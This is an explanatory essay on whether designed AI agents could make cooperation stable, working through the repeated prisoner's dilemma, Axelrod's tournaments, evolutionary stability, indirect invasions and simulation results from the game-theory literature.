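# Whether designed AI agents could make cooperation the norm, and the evolutionary objection that defectors would invade

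## The claim, the objection and the game they share

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by haggling over a price, trading shares or steering a car through traffic. Increasingly, AI agents deal with each other. Some of these encounters are cooperation problems, in which both sides would gain from working together but each has a reason to defect, or take advantage of the other. AI agents seem to offer a way round such problems because people decide how they behave. Developers could build agents that cooperate even when it would be in an agent's interest to defect, and if enough developers did so, cooperation would become the norm.

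The objection comes from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population according to the rewards they bring. A designer can choose how agents behave at first, but users then copy the agents that earn more and switch off the ones that earn less. An agent earns the most among trusting cooperators by taking what the others give and returning nothing. If that is right, cooperation could die out even if every agent was designed to cooperate.

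Researchers who take the hope seriously call their field Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's aims, which include building machines with the skills cooperation requires. In one example, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. A second car would make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) adds that AI agents differ from the players game theorists usually study, since an agent may, for instance, meet an exact copy of itself or read its opponent's source code. In a talk of the same title, Conitzer (2023) suggested that such differences might help to avoid tragedies of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource.

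Choosing how an agent behaves is hard, though, because builders often choose its goals and let the behaviour follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a case in which nearly perfect goals end in disaster. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent wants that too, but also gets a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, split equally if they tie. When both pick 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both pick 0. With enough quality levels, this happens even if the bonus is an arbitrarily small fraction of the stakes.

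The designers are playing a game too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a lower game played by the agents and an upper game in which the designers choose which agents to send in. Suppose two rival firms each send a program into a single encounter where a program gains by exploiting the other, and neither program can inspect the other. Each firm then does better by sending a program that exploits. So people can choose cooperation but may have no reason to.

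### One round

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave it its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players move at the same time, and each either cooperates or defects. The table shows what the row player receives.

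| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 4 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

These numbers could describe a game in which each player starts with 1 and cooperates by giving up that 1 so that the other player receives 3. Two cooperators then each end with 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, while two defectors each keep their 1.

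If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs and assumes nothing about what the other will do.

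Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 4.

### Many rounds

The best-known way to encourage cooperation is to repeat the game. A player who expects to meet the same partner again risks losing that partner's future cooperation by defecting now.

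If both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, nothing they do in round 100 can bring a later reward or punishment, so both defect in that round. Because defection in round 100 is certain, cooperating in round 99 can't be rewarded either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists avoid this by supposing that after every round the game continues with some probability δ, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is four when δ = 0.75.

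To compare games of different lengths, they use a discounted average payoff. If a player receives π₁ in round one, π₂ in round two and so on, the average is

(1 − δ)(π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + …).

Each round counts in proportion to the chance that play reaches it, and the factor in front makes the weights add up to 1. With δ = 0.75, the first round has a quarter of the weight and all later rounds together have the rest.

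A strategy in the repeated game is a complete plan, giving a move for every possible history of play. Four simple ones do most of the work in this subject. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore history. *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects for good. When always defect meets tit for tat, it collects 4 in the first round and 1 in every round after that, for an average of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. Two tit-for-tat players get 3. The other pairings follow in the same way:

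| Average payoff at δ = 0.75 | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit for tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Tit for tat** | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |

So against a partner who plays tit for tat, a purely selfish player should cooperate. How likely must another round be for that to hold? Always defect earns (1 − δ)T + δP against tit for tat, and cooperation earns R. Cooperation does at least as well when

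R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, that is, when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3, which corresponds to an expected game length of only 1.5 rounds.

No other deviation needs checking against grim trigger, because grim trigger never cooperates again after one defection, and the best course is then to keep defecting. Tit for tat is more forgiving, so a player could also defect once, cooperate while it retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation. This earns T and then S in place of R and R, so tit for tat deters it only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). With the payoffs used here, that threshold is also 1/3. At δ = 0.75 the one-off defector averages 2.69, less than the 3 from continued cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in the literature, grim trigger deters defection from δ = 1/2, but tit for tat only from 2/3.

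### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. The first tournament drew 14 entries. Each played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and tit for tat, written by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod explained that it never defects first, retaliates promptly, forgives promptly, doesn't try to outscore its partner and is easy to understand. He and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton then applied the idea to biology. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) concluded that reciprocity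 can get started in an asocial world, thrive among many different strategies and resist invasion once established.

Tit for tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament is encouraging for designers of AI agents, but later work has made it look more conditional. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so the original victory was not a fluke. But the mix of entries favored tit for tat. Entrants knew how the first tournament had gone, many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat, and players cooperated on 75% of moves.

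A strategy's rank depends heavily on which others enter. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from a modern library, computer-trained strategies took seven of the top eight places, partly by exploiting weaker programs while cooperating with strong ones. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came sixteenth, and tit for tat finished lower. Errors hurt tit for tat too. When each move in the original field had a 1% chance of being reversed, cooperation fell to 65% of moves and tit for tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Tit for tat had earlier come fourteenth of fifty in a mid-2000s anniversary tournament that kept close to Axelrod's design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

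To get beyond a single contest, Axelrod simulated a sequence of generations in which each strategy's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. After a thousand generations, tit for tat was the most successful strategy and still the fastest growing. However, only the original entries could take part, whereas the evolutionary objection is about new strategies arriving.

### What it takes to invade

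Suppose a few newcomers using one strategy, the mutant, enter a large population in which nearly everyone uses another, the resident. The usual rule for what happens next is the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy's share in the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Strategies that earn more than the average grow, and those that earn less shrink. The "generations" can be biological, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that they can equally be rounds of imitation. The rule assumes that only payoff in the game decides what gets copied, which is a large assumption for AI systems.

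In the one-shot dilemma, suppose half the population cooperates, half defects, and partners meet at random. Cooperators average 1.5, defectors average 2.5, and the population averages 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 37.5% in one generation. Defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators at every mixture, so the decline never reverses.

Repetition changes this. Let a share *x* of the population play tit for tat and the rest always defect, with δ = 0.75. From the table above, tit for tat averages 0.75 + 2.25*x* and always defect averages 1 + 0.75*x*. The two are equal when *x* = 1/6. Above one sixth, tit for tat spreads until it has taken over, and below one sixth it dies out. A lone defector therefore fails among reciprocators, but a lone reciprocator also fails among defectors, earning 0.75 against their 1. Design has an advantage over natural evolution here because a company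 can release enough tit-for-tat agents in an afternoon to pass the threshold, while in natural evolution reciprocators must first reach one sixth of the population by some other means.

Whether a resident strategy can hold its position depends on how one treats ties, and theorists have separate names for the possibilities. V(A, B) denotes the payoff of strategy A against strategy B.

A strategy A is a *Nash equilibrium* if no one can gain by switching while everyone else plays A, so V(A, A) ≥ V(M, A) for every alternative M. It is a *strict equilibrium* if anyone who switches does worse, so V(A, A) > V(M, A) for every alternative M.

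The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, in 1972, and a paper with George Price made the concept widely known a year later. Writing V(X, Y) for the payoff to X against Y, a strategy A is an ESS if, for every mutant M, either V(A, A) > V(M, A), or V(A, A) = V(M, A) and V(A, M) > V(M, M). Payoffs against the resident are compared first because rare mutants meet residents almost all the time. The rare meetings with mutants matter only if those payoffs tie, and then the resident must do strictly better. Equivalently, there is some small share of the population below which any single mutant strategy earns strictly less than the resident. *Neutral stability* relaxes the tie-break, requiring only that the resident do at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself.

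Always cooperate fails at the first step, since a defector earns 4 against it and a cooperator only 3. Tit for tat resists always defect, which earns 1.75 against it, well under the 3 that tit for tat earns against itself. If the mutant is always cooperate, both strategies earn 3 against tit for tat and 3 against the mutant, so they tie at the first step and again on the tie-break. Tit for tat is therefore neutrally stable but not an ESS. Selection does not remove the unconditional cooperators, and their numbers can rise by chance.

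Everyone is still cooperating at that point, but unconditional cooperators are defenceless against defectors. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) argues that every strategy in the repeated game has some weakness of this sort. For years the literature seemed to contradict itself about whether any strategy could be evolutionarily stable. Axelrod and Hamilton had said tit for tat was, while others proved that no strategy in the repeated game could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were using slightly different definitions of stability. Tit for tat is stable if the definition requires only that no rare newcomer does strictly better, but not if it requires that every rare newcomer does strictly worse.

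Another reason not to expect too much from repetition alone is that it makes cooperation possible but leaves defection an equilibrium too. By the folk theorem, when δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the mutual-defection payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium. These outcomes include permanent cooperation at 3 each, permanent defection at 1 each, and infinitely many others, some of which give one player more than the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that in experiments with repeated games, standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection. Someone building agents therefore has to get them all to the same good equilibrium.

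### What a designer can alter

The most obvious change is to use a different strategy. Tit for tat is one of infinitely many, and others may resist drift for longer or cope better with mistakes. The objection is strongest against this change, because its theorems are about strategies.

A designer can also change what agents know about each other. In the games above, a player sees only past moves. A program that can recognise a copy of itself, or read its opponent's code before moving, may be able to refuse to cooperate with a defector from the first round.

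The rules can also change. If every defection in the one-shot game is fined 2, defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating still earns 3 and 0, so cooperation dominates. Someone has to detect the defections, collect the fines and bear the cost of doing both. Dafoe and colleagues want machines to have four capabilities: understanding and communication, which mostly concern what agents know of each other, and commitment and institutions, which mostly concern the rules. Very little of their programme depends on finding a better strategy for the unmodified game.

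Finally, a designer may have some influence over who is in the population. The one-sixth threshold depends on partners meeting at random, and the danger from mutants depends on anyone being able to enter. A firm that runs a closed marketplace for agents can vet entrants and choose who deals with whom. If it releases the same agents onto the open internet, it can do neither, and they will have to deal with whatever other people have built.

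## Why no strategy in the repeated game is finally stable

Tit for tat keeps defectors out, but unconditional cooperators can drift into the population, and defectors can then invade. The strongest form of the objection is that something similar can happen to every strategy in the repeated game, even one with unlimited memory and computing power. A cleverer strategy than tit for tat may make cooperation last longer, but it can't make it permanent.

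### Why there is always a tie

When everyone uses the same strategy and nobody makes mistakes, only one history of play occurs. If that strategy is tit for tat, the history contains no defections, so nobody ever has to retaliate. A player who always cooperates therefore earns the same payoff as one who plays tit for tat.

The same reasoning works for any resident strategy A. Some histories never come up when A plays itself, and a strategy M could differ from A only in what it does after one of them. The moves and payoffs are then the same whether A meets A, M meets A or M meets M. A ties with M on both parts of the ESS test, so A is not an ESS. M is a *neutral mutant*.

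This applies to always defect too. Unconditional defectors never cooperate, so a strategy that returns cooperation but otherwise defects earns the same payoff of 1 against them as they earn against each other.

The argument depends on agents never making mistakes. If they sometimes do, every sequence of moves has some chance of occurring, and stable strategies become possible, as Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*.

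A neutral mutant would keep its initial share of an infinitely large population, but in a finite one chance moves that share up and down. A single neutral mutant among N agents eventually takes over with probability 1/N. In a population of 1,000, about one such mutant in 1,000 takes over and the rest die out, but new ones keep arriving.

### How cooperation gives way to defection

In the standard example, unconditional cooperators have started to join a population of tit-for-tat players. Let *y* be the share of unconditional cooperators, and use the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 with δ = 0.75. Everyone cooperates, so everyone earns 3.

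Now add a few unconditional defectors. A defector earns 4 against an unconditional cooperator and 1.75 against a tit-for-tat player, so on average it earns

4*y* + 1.75(1 − *y*) = 1.75 + 2.25*y*.

This is more than 3 when 2.25*y* > 1.25, or *y* > 5/9. For any payoffs, the condition is

*y* > (R − (1 − δ)T − δP) / (δ(T − P)).

Making the game longer raises the threshold towards a limit of (R − P)/(T − P) as δ approaches 1, which is 2/3 here. So if more than two thirds of a population cooperate unconditionally, rare defectors will earn more than the residents however long the game is expected to last.

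Defectors can earn more at first and still fail to take over, because they profit mainly from unconditional cooperators, whose share falls fastest. As those cooperators disappear, defectors lose their advantage. Let *t* be the share playing tit for tat and *d* the share of defectors. Tit for tat's payoff minus the population average is *d*(1.5*t* − 0.25). As long as any defectors are present, tit for tat's share grows when it is above one sixth and shrinks when it is below. The threshold was the same when defectors were its only rivals.

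Suppose drift has brought unconditional cooperators to 70% of the population, leaving tit for tat at 30%. A few defectors enter and spread, peaking at roughly a fifth of the population. They then die out, and tit for tat ends up more common than before. But if unconditional cooperators have reached 90%, tit for tat is at 10%, which is below one sixth, and the defectors take over completely. Game theorists call this an *indirect invasion*, because always defect could invade tit for tat only after the neutral mutant had spread.

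Any strategy that cooperates with its own copies has a similar weakness. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) shows this by constructing a twin of the resident strategy that makes the moves two residents would make together, but ignores what its opponent does. Against a resident, the twin plays exactly as another resident would. But it can't punish anyone, so the best reply to it is to defect in every round.

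For tit for tat or grim trigger, the recipe produces a strategy that always cooperates. It also works on more elaborate strategies, such as one that opens with a particular sequence of moves as a password, cooperates with anyone who gives the same password, and defects against everyone else. Here the recipe produces a strategy that gives the password and then cooperates with everyone.

### How defection gives way to cooperation

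Populations of defectors are vulnerable in the same way. *Suspicious tit for tat* defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Among unconditional defectors, it therefore defects in every round and earns 1, the same as they do, so it can spread by drift.

Once suspicious tit for tat is common, a strategy that makes the first friendly move can profit. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses *cooperate-tit-for-tat*, which cooperates unconditionally in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's last move. It earns 0 in round one, when suspicious tit for tat defects. Suspicious tit for tat then copies its cooperation, so both cooperate from round two onwards. With δ = 0.75, the average payoffs are as follows.

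| Average payoff | vs always defect | vs suspicious tit for tat | vs cooperate-tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 2.31 |
| **Suspicious tit for tat** | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| **Cooperate-tit-for-tat** | 0.56 | 2.25 | 3 |

If a share *s* of the population plays suspicious tit for tat and the rest always defect, a rare cooperate-tit-for-tat player earns about 0.56 + 1.69*s*, while the residents all earn 1. The rare player therefore does better than the residents when *s* is above 7/27, or about 26%.

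Cooperate-tit-for-tat doesn't drive out suspicious tit for tat, which gains from defecting in the first round of their encounters. When cooperate-tit-for-tat makes up five sixths of the population and suspicious tit for tat one sixth, each earns 2.875, close to the 3 that full cooperation would bring.

On these two routes, a neutral mutant has to drift to 26% of the population before defection becomes vulnerable, and to 56% before cooperation does. That difference alone would make a given neutral mutant about twice as likely to reach the first threshold as the second. But how often either change happens also depends on how often mutation produces the strategies involved, so the thresholds don't show that cooperation will be more common.

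The theory predicts cycles in which cooperation breaks down and later returns. The evolutionary objection is therefore overstated if it claims that a population of cooperators must eventually be replaced permanently by defectors.

### What the theorems prove

Several theorists contributed to the case that no strategy is stable, and their results differ in strength. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein published an early two-page comment in 1984 on gaps in the logic of tit for tat. *In and out of equilibrium II* (Van Veelen and García, 2012) credits them with the result that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is an ESS. The tie argument is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show that the ties do any harm.

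*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed how two mutants can undermine a resident strategy together. When the resident is tit for tat, the mutants are suspicious tit for tat and tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit for tat and tit for two tats cooperate with each other, so they earn the same until suspicious tit for tat appears.

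When tit for tat meets suspicious tit for tat, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting for the rest of the game and tit for tat averages only 1.71. Against the same opponent, tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection, so both cooperate from then on and it averages 2.25. As long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, selection therefore favours tit for two tats over tit for tat, and its spread no longer depends on luck. That spread in turn benefits the suspicious players, who average 3.25 against tit for two tats but only 2.29 against tit for tat.

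A similar pair exists for every pure strategy when the game is likely enough to continue. Every pure strategy has a fixed response to an unexpected move, and there could always be a partner who rewards a different response. A mutant that gives the rewarded response does as well as the resident in ordinary play and better when it meets such a partner.

Boyd and Lorberbaum used a different test of stability from Maynard Smith's, which considers only one kind of mutant at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, if a resident strategy ties with a mutant, their test requires the resident to do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy. They concluded that their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

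Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the negative result from single strategies to mixtures of finitely many pure strategies in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989). In 1994 Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended it to strategies that randomise. He and three colleagues later pointed out in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* that the negative result makes it hard to predict which strategies can remain common.

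Some instability of this kind is harmless, though. Volij gives an example with three strategies, labelled here X, Y and Z. X and Y earn 3 against themselves and against each other, while Z earns at most 1 against either. Because X and Y tie, neither is an ESS, and a population can drift from one to the other. But Z can't invade at any point along the way.

Matthijs van Veelen turned this distinction into a definition in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). A strategy is robust if its neutral mutants, and the neutral mutants of those mutants, never give any other strategy an advantage. The population may still drift within this group of equivalent strategies, but selection removes anything from outside it. For a designer this would be as good as an ESS, because the agents' code might change but their behaviour towards each other would stay the same.

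No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets even this weaker standard. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that in repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant a selective advantage, provided the continuation probability is high enough. In an earlier version, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, van Veelen and García (2010) wrote that these paths out of equilibrium generally lead both towards more cooperation and towards less.

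The claim that no strategy is finally stable rests on this theorem. It establishes that every equilibrium has a way out, but not how long a population will take to find it.

### What happens in simulations

If the right mutants were rare enough, the theorem would have little practical importance. García and van Veelen tested whether they were by simulating populations of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a list of internal states, each of which specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The strategy "always defect" needs one state, and "tit for tat" needs two. García and van Veelen put no limit on the number of states, so the automata could approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

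Every population began with only defectors. In each generation, agents met in random pairs and played the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75. The program then drew the next generation at random, with each agent's chance of reproducing proportional to its payoff. Each new agent had a 0.0001 probability of mutating, so a population of 1,000 produced a mutant about once every ten generations. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move a state specified, or change which state came next. A series of mutations could turn any automaton into any other.

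The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. To find out why, García and van Veelen identified the strategies that made up at least 90% of the population at each point, which let them ignore mutants that quickly vanished. They then looked at how each equilibrium broke down. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

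They also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, to check whether a common strategy was a Nash equilibrium. In large populations, nearly all common strategies were. The populations were therefore cycling between equilibria, staying at each for a while and leaving it after a neutral mutant had spread.

These simulations help explain why some earlier ones made cooperation look secure. *No Strategy Can Win* notes that David Fogel's 1993 simulations, most of which lasted 200 generations, showed cooperation emerging among defectors but were too short to show whether it would later collapse. In 1991, Kristian Lindgren had run simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles. Even Axelrod's evolutionary simulations, published in 1987, sometimes showed cooperation collapsing, though they used populations of only 20 and ran for at most 150 generations.

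García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies have the same problem. The theorem covers every rule that assigns a move to each history, including rules that no computer could carry out, so making an agent more intelligent only changes which of these rules it uses. But these rules respond only to past moves, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can also inspect its opponent's program.

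They argue that researchers should pay more attention to how new strategies arise. Cooperation collapses only if the right mutants appear in the right order, so a process that rarely produced unconditional cooperators would block the most obvious route away from tit for tat. The theorem guarantees that other routes exist, but they may be harder to find. Whether anything comparable to mutation happens among AI systems is a separate question.

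The 2010 paper concludes that populations will on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative, even though cycles could in principle consist mostly of defection, with short bursts of cooperation. The two routes above help explain this average. Unconditional cooperators don't last long because defectors can invade them directly. Defectors who would reciprocate cooperation can in turn be invaded by anyone willing to start it.

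### How much stability is possible

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak gave the best-known defence of Axelrod's conclusions. They accept that no strategy is an ESS but think weaker forms of stability are still worth having. In 1995 they showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many neutrally stable strategies, with levels of cooperation ranging from none to complete.

Tit for tat and always defect are both neutrally stable, so neutral stability doesn't distinguish them. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, instead compared how large a share of the population different strategies need to resist invasion. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate against defection need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need a larger share, and pure defection needs the largest. Bendor and Swistak conclude that part of Axelrod's evolutionary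 account is false, but that his main intuition about retaliatory cooperators is correct by this one measure.

The difference can be large in a contest between tit for tat and always defect. At δ = 0.75, tit for tat spreads once it exceeds one sixth of the population, so always defect needs more than five sixths to be safe from it. At δ = 0.99, or an expected 100 rounds, tit for tat needs only about 0.5% of the population and always defect needs about 99.5%. If games are long, a small group of reciprocators can therefore take over a population of defectors, but not the reverse.

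This is consistent with García and van Veelen's theorem, because the two results concern different threats. Bendor and Swistak's measure shows how large an influx of newcomers a strategy can withstand. Drift can reduce a strategy's share without any such influx. A neutral mutant earns the same payoff as the residents, so selection doesn't restore their numbers when it spreads, and their share can fall below the level they need to resist invasion.

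The comparison suggests that a designer could keep defectors from invading by continually replacing unconditional cooperators with tit-for-tat agents. In the example with unconditional cooperators, rare defectors earn less than the residents as long as tit for tat makes up more than 4/9 of the population, so the designer would need to keep its share above that level. This would require monitoring how agents respond to defection even while everyone is cooperating, since that is the only way to tell the two strategies apart. It would also mean intervening in the population instead of relying on tit for tat to remain stable on its own.

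### When simpler strategies have an advantage

So far, the ability to retaliate has carried no penalty, which is why tit for tat ties with always cooperate. But tit for tat, unlike always cooperate, has to remember the other player's last move. If using memory or computing time lowers the payoff even slightly, the tie disappears. Game theorists usually measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states its automaton needs. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they weigh simplicity against payoff.

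Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) studied infinitely repeated games with no discounting. They favoured the simpler of two strategies only when both earned the same in the population as a whole, including its few mutants. They showed that any strategy that is stable by this standard must cooperate with its own copies after some opening phase.

A newcomer can invade a population whose residents don't fully cooperate. The residents can't have unused states, because a simpler version without those states would replace them, so the newcomer can work out how to deal with them without triggering a hidden, permanent punishment. It can do as well as a resident when it meets residents and cooperate fully when it recognises its own kind, so it earns more than the residents and spreads.

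Volij gave simplicity a higher priority and got the opposite result. His model ranks strategies first by their payoff against the resident strategy, then breaks ties by simplicity, and breaks any remaining ties by payoff against mutants. Always defect is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Suspicious tit for tat earns as much as always defect among defectors, but it needs two states instead of one, so selection removes it before it can help cooperators invade.

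Cooperative strategies have no such protection. Always cooperate is simpler than tit for tat and now does strictly better, so it can spread and leave the population open to defectors. For more complex cooperative strategies, Volij's twin ignores its opponent but has as many states as the original, so it can't be ruled out as more complex.

Volij also modelled agents whose strategies are automata with a limited number of states. The agents observe a sample of the population and switch to the best reply. With probability one, everyone ends up always defecting. Of the results here, this one comes closest to the crude version of the objection, that defection is permanent.

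The disagreement is partly about which ranking of strategies makes sense. Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's ranking makes preferences discontinuous. An agent may prefer a complex strategy when even a tiny share of the population are mutants, but a simpler one when there are none. Ordinary expected-utility preferences don't change abruptly like this.

Van Veelen and García's 2012 paper avoids the issue by subtracting a small fixed amount from a strategy's payoff for each state. However small the deduction, always defect is again the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this model. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, no mutant strategy with less than one sixth of the population can gain on it, and this threshold holds for any deduction, however small.

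In simulations, however, small costs made much less difference. As the cost per state fell, average cooperation rose and seemed to approach the level found with no costs. When the cost of an extra state is very small, suspicious tit for tat does only slightly worse than always defect, and chance can still make it common in a finite population. Cooperators can then invade as before.

Selection acts more reliably on small differences in larger populations. Van Veelen and García found that larger populations cooperated less for a given penalty per state. If AI agents exist in very large numbers, even a tiny advantage from leaving out the capacity to retaliate could make cooperation harder to sustain.

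## How long cooperation lasts, and which strategies prolong it

Cooperation that always breaks down eventually may still prevail most of the time, which could be good enough for a designer. The theorems on stability don't show how often it prevails, so researchers calculate or simulate how much time a finite population spends in each state. Their results depend on which strategies can arise, how often agents make mistakes, and who meets whom.

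### Time spent in each part of the cycle

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak modelled a population of agents with three possible strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit for tat. The population cycled from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, then back to defection. Although always defect was the only strict equilibrium, the population could spend almost all of its time at tit for tat.

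This can happen because some steps of the cycle are much easier than others. Take 100 agents whose games last 100 rounds on average, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Among defectors, a single tit-for-tat agent earns slightly less than the rest, but two earn more because they cooperate with each other for the whole game. A population of defectors can therefore collapse once one tit-for-tat mutant happens to leave one extra copy. Unconditional cooperators are also replaced quickly. But they can replace tit for tat only by drift, and each mutant has just a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The population therefore spends the most time at tit for tat.

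How long cooperation lasts may depend on the model's short list of strategies. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) proposes principles for choosing them, the first being that the set should be unbiased. A list that includes tit for tat but not its suspicious version, which opens with a defection, arguably favours cooperation from the start. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), Matthijs van Veelen, Julián García, David Rand and Nowak allowed any finite automaton to arise as a mutant. The population still cycled, but defection was substantially more common than cooperation.

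That is gloomier than van Veelen and García's conclusion two years earlier that populations would on average be reasonably cooperative. The repeated game seems to have no single typical level of cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found something similar when they evolved strategies that set a probability of cooperating after each recent outcome. Changing the mutation rate, the agents' replacement rate or their memory length could shift the population from cooperation to defection.

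### What one mistake does

In all the cycles above, agents carry out their strategies perfectly. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, and tit for tat performs badly when they do. The table shows two pairs of agents, in each of which one agent defects by mistake in round two. That agent's move is listed first.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat agents | Two win-stay, lose-shift agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
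| 2 | **Defect**, cooperate | **Defect**, cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

The tit-for-tat agents take turns retaliating until there is another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) points out that in a very long game, the four possible outcomes become equally common. Each agent then averages (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2 here instead of 3. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because the agents also wait longer for the mistake that ends the retaliation.

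*Win-stay, lose-shift* recovers in two rounds. An agent using it repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. In round two, the agent that defected gets 4, so it defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they switch back to cooperation.

To see when this deters deliberate defection, compare the two rounds a defection affects. The defector gets T and then P, where it would have had R and R. Defecting doesn't pay if

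R + δR ≥ T + δP, that is, if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, so a single round of punishment is never enough in a game that might end.

Win-stay, lose-shift also resists the drift that undermines tit for tat. After one mistaken defection against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting until another mistake stops it. In a long game with rare mistakes, it exploits the cooperator about half the time, averaging 3.5 while the cooperator averages 1.5, so unconditional cooperators can't spread. A designer might hesitate to release such agents because they take advantage of anyone who is too trusting to retaliate.

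These strategies are also weak against defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with an unconditional defector in every other round, so at δ = 0.75 its average payoff is only 0.43, compared with 0.75 for tit for tat. It maintains cooperation well, but to spread among defectors it needs more than two thirds of the population, while tit for tat needs one sixth.

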